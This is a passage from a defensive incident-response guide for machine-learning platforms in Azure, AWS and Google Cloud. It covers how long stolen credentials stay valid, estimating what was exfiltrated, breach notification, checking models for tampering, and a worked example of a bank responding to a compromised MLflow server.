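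Removing a role from an identity usually takes effect within about ten minutes if the role was assigned directly. If the identity gets its permissions from a group, removing the identity from that group can take several hours to take effect, because its token still records the old membership. Microsoft also lists a permission to revoke all of a user-assigned identity's existing tokens, but the bank should test this before relying on it.

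| Credential | How long it can work if nobody acts | What ends it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Azure storage account key | Indefinitely | Changing the key |
| Google service account key | Usually indefinitely | Disabling or deleting the key, or disabling the account |
| Azure link signed with an account key | Until the date its creator chose | Changing the key |
| Azure user delegation link | Up to 7 days | Revoking the delegation key or removing the signer's roles |
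| S3 presigned link | Up to 7 days if signed with a user's static key, otherwise as long as the signing credential | Revoking the signing credential |
| AWS role credentials | 1 hour by default and up to 12 hours for a session; about 6 hours on a virtual machine | Revoking the role's sessions |
| Google service account token | 1 hour by default, up to 12 hours | Disabling the account or applying a deny policy |
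| Azure managed identity token | About 24 hours | Removing the identity's roles |

### Estimating what the attacker copied

The investigation should cover the period from the last date the bank knows the platform was clean to the date the last stolen credential stopped working. If it covers only the period before the bank patched the server, it may miss most of the theft.

The bank lists every file read with each credential while the attacker could have had it, then crosses off the reads that match a known job. Reads from the attacker's known addresses give a minimum for the loss, and all the unexplained reads together give a maximum if the logs are complete. Google Cloud also advises customers to check whether the stolen identity acted through other accounts, because those reads may be logged under another name.

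The bank should then add up the bytes read from each file. If someone read 50 MB of a 50 MB model, they have all of it. A thief can fetch a large model in pieces from several addresses, so the total for the file matters more than the size of any one request.

Registry logs help show what the attacker was looking for. An attacker who opened the entries for three fraud models and then read the file for one of them probably wanted that model. But an attacker who goes straight to storage leaves no trace in the registry.

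If nobody had turned on logging for a bucket, the bank should assume that the attacker copied everything the credential could read there. Even a short attack doesn't rule this out, because at 1 Gbit/s an attacker can copy 450 GB in an hour. Usage graphs or the provider's bill may show how much data left the account, and therefore the most the attacker could have taken, but they won't show which files the attacker took.

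### Decisions after data or weights are copied

The bank can replace a stolen key, but it can't recall a stolen dataset or model. It still has to decide whom to tell, whether to keep using the model and whether it can trust the files that remain.

If the attacker may have copied personal data, the law may require the bank to report it. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Waiting for a complete list of stolen files could mean missing the deadline, but the company can send a first notice and add details later. If the risk to people is high, it must also tell those affected. Other countries have different rules, so the bank should involve a lawyer on the first day.

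Whether to retrain a model depends on how much the bank relied on the model's secrecy. The fraud model is much less useful once a criminal can study it, so the bank should replace it. The bank should train the replacement on newer data or different inputs, because retraining on the same data in the same way may produce a model that misses many of the same fraudulent payments. Until the replacement is ready, staff can review more of the large payments that the old model approves.

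For a company that sells access to a language model, retraining costs far more and doesn't disable the stolen version. It may be better to spend the money on a successor that makes the stolen model less attractive. If the thief took only an adapter for a base model they can't obtain, the company may not need to replace anything yet.

An attacker who could write to storage may also have altered a model. On S3, even a signed link can be enough, because uploading through it replaces any existing file with the same name. The bank can check each model by comparing its fingerprint, a short value that changes if the file does, with one recorded after training. This works only if the original fingerprint was kept somewhere the attacker couldn't write. The bank should also check that each registry entry still points to the right file.

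Testing the model's accuracy is a weaker check. An attacker could make the fraud model approve payments with one unusual feature and leave everything else unchanged, and the test data might not include any such payments. If the bank has no reliable fingerprint, it should restore a backup from before the attack or retrain from data it trusts.

### An incident at the bank

Suppose the bank has exposed its MLflow server to the internet, and an attacker uses an unreported flaw to run code on it. The server copies approved models into Azure ML, so its managed identity has write access to the workspace. The attacker obtains a token for that identity and uses it to retrieve the keys saved in the datastores.

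| Time | What the team does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:00 | An analyst reads an alert that the server's identity requested the workspace's secrets at 08:52 | No administrator or scheduled job made the request |
| 09:10 | The team blocks the server's connections and leaves it running | The attacker loses the server but still has the keys and a token |
| 09:15 | One engineer removes the identity's roles and changes both keys to the workspace's storage account, while another copies the server's memory and disk | By 09:30 the token and the old keys no longer work; notebooks stop until the engineer updates the workspace and datastores |
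| 11:00 | The team copies the logs to a separate account and searches them | The attacker first ran code on the server at 06:14 |
| 12:00 | An analyst totals the reads from the attacker's address | The attacker copied the whole fraud model and a notebook that shows 3,000 customers' payments |
| 14:00 | The team checks file changes and the job history | The attacker added hidden code to another notebook, but nobody has run it; there are no unfamiliar jobs on the training cluster |
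| 16:00 | An engineer compares the stored models with their original fingerprints | All of them match |
| 18:00 | The team starts a new MLflow server on a private network, with a new identity that cannot reach the workspace | Scientists can work again |
| Wednesday 08:30 | An analyst looks at overnight traffic from all the bank's storage accounts | 60 GB has left an archive that nobody uses |

The archive belonged to a project that ended in 2023. Its datastore still held a key, but the employee who created the key had left, and nobody had added it to the bank's inventory. The attacker retrieved this key along with the others. On Tuesday the engineer changed only the keys in the inventory, so the stolen key still gave access to the archive for another 23 hours.

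The team changes both the archive's keys and turns on storage logging for the archive. Within an hour, the log shows refused requests from the address that attacked the MLflow server, which confirms that the attacker had the key. The engineer could have found the forgotten datastore on Tuesday by listing the datastores in Azure ML instead of relying on the inventory.

The mistake also makes the loss much harder to estimate. The archive holds 800 GB of customer records, and without a log the bank can't tell which 60 GB the attacker took, so it has to treat all the records as exposed. The bank learned about the notebook at noon on Tuesday, so it has until noon on Friday to notify the regulator. It sends its first notice, covering both thefts, on Thursday, and starts to contact the customers whose records are in the archive.

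The bank also decides to retrain the fraud model on newer payments. It reports the flaw to MLflow's developers and keeps the new server on the private network because there is no patch yet.

By Wednesday afternoon, all the stolen keys have stopped working and the managed identity's token has expired. But the attacker may have used the token to create user delegation links, which can last seven days. These links fail while the old identity has no roles, but they could work again if an administrator restored its roles. The team therefore leaves the identity without roles and keeps the case open for another week.

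The following Wednesday, the head of security reviews the evidence. The team has replaced every credential in a fresh list of datastores, and the logs contain no successful request from the attacker since the archive's keys changed. The bank knows how the attacker got in, has checked its models and has notified the regulator. The head of security closes the case, with an instruction to reopen it if anyone tries the old keys from inside the bank's network.
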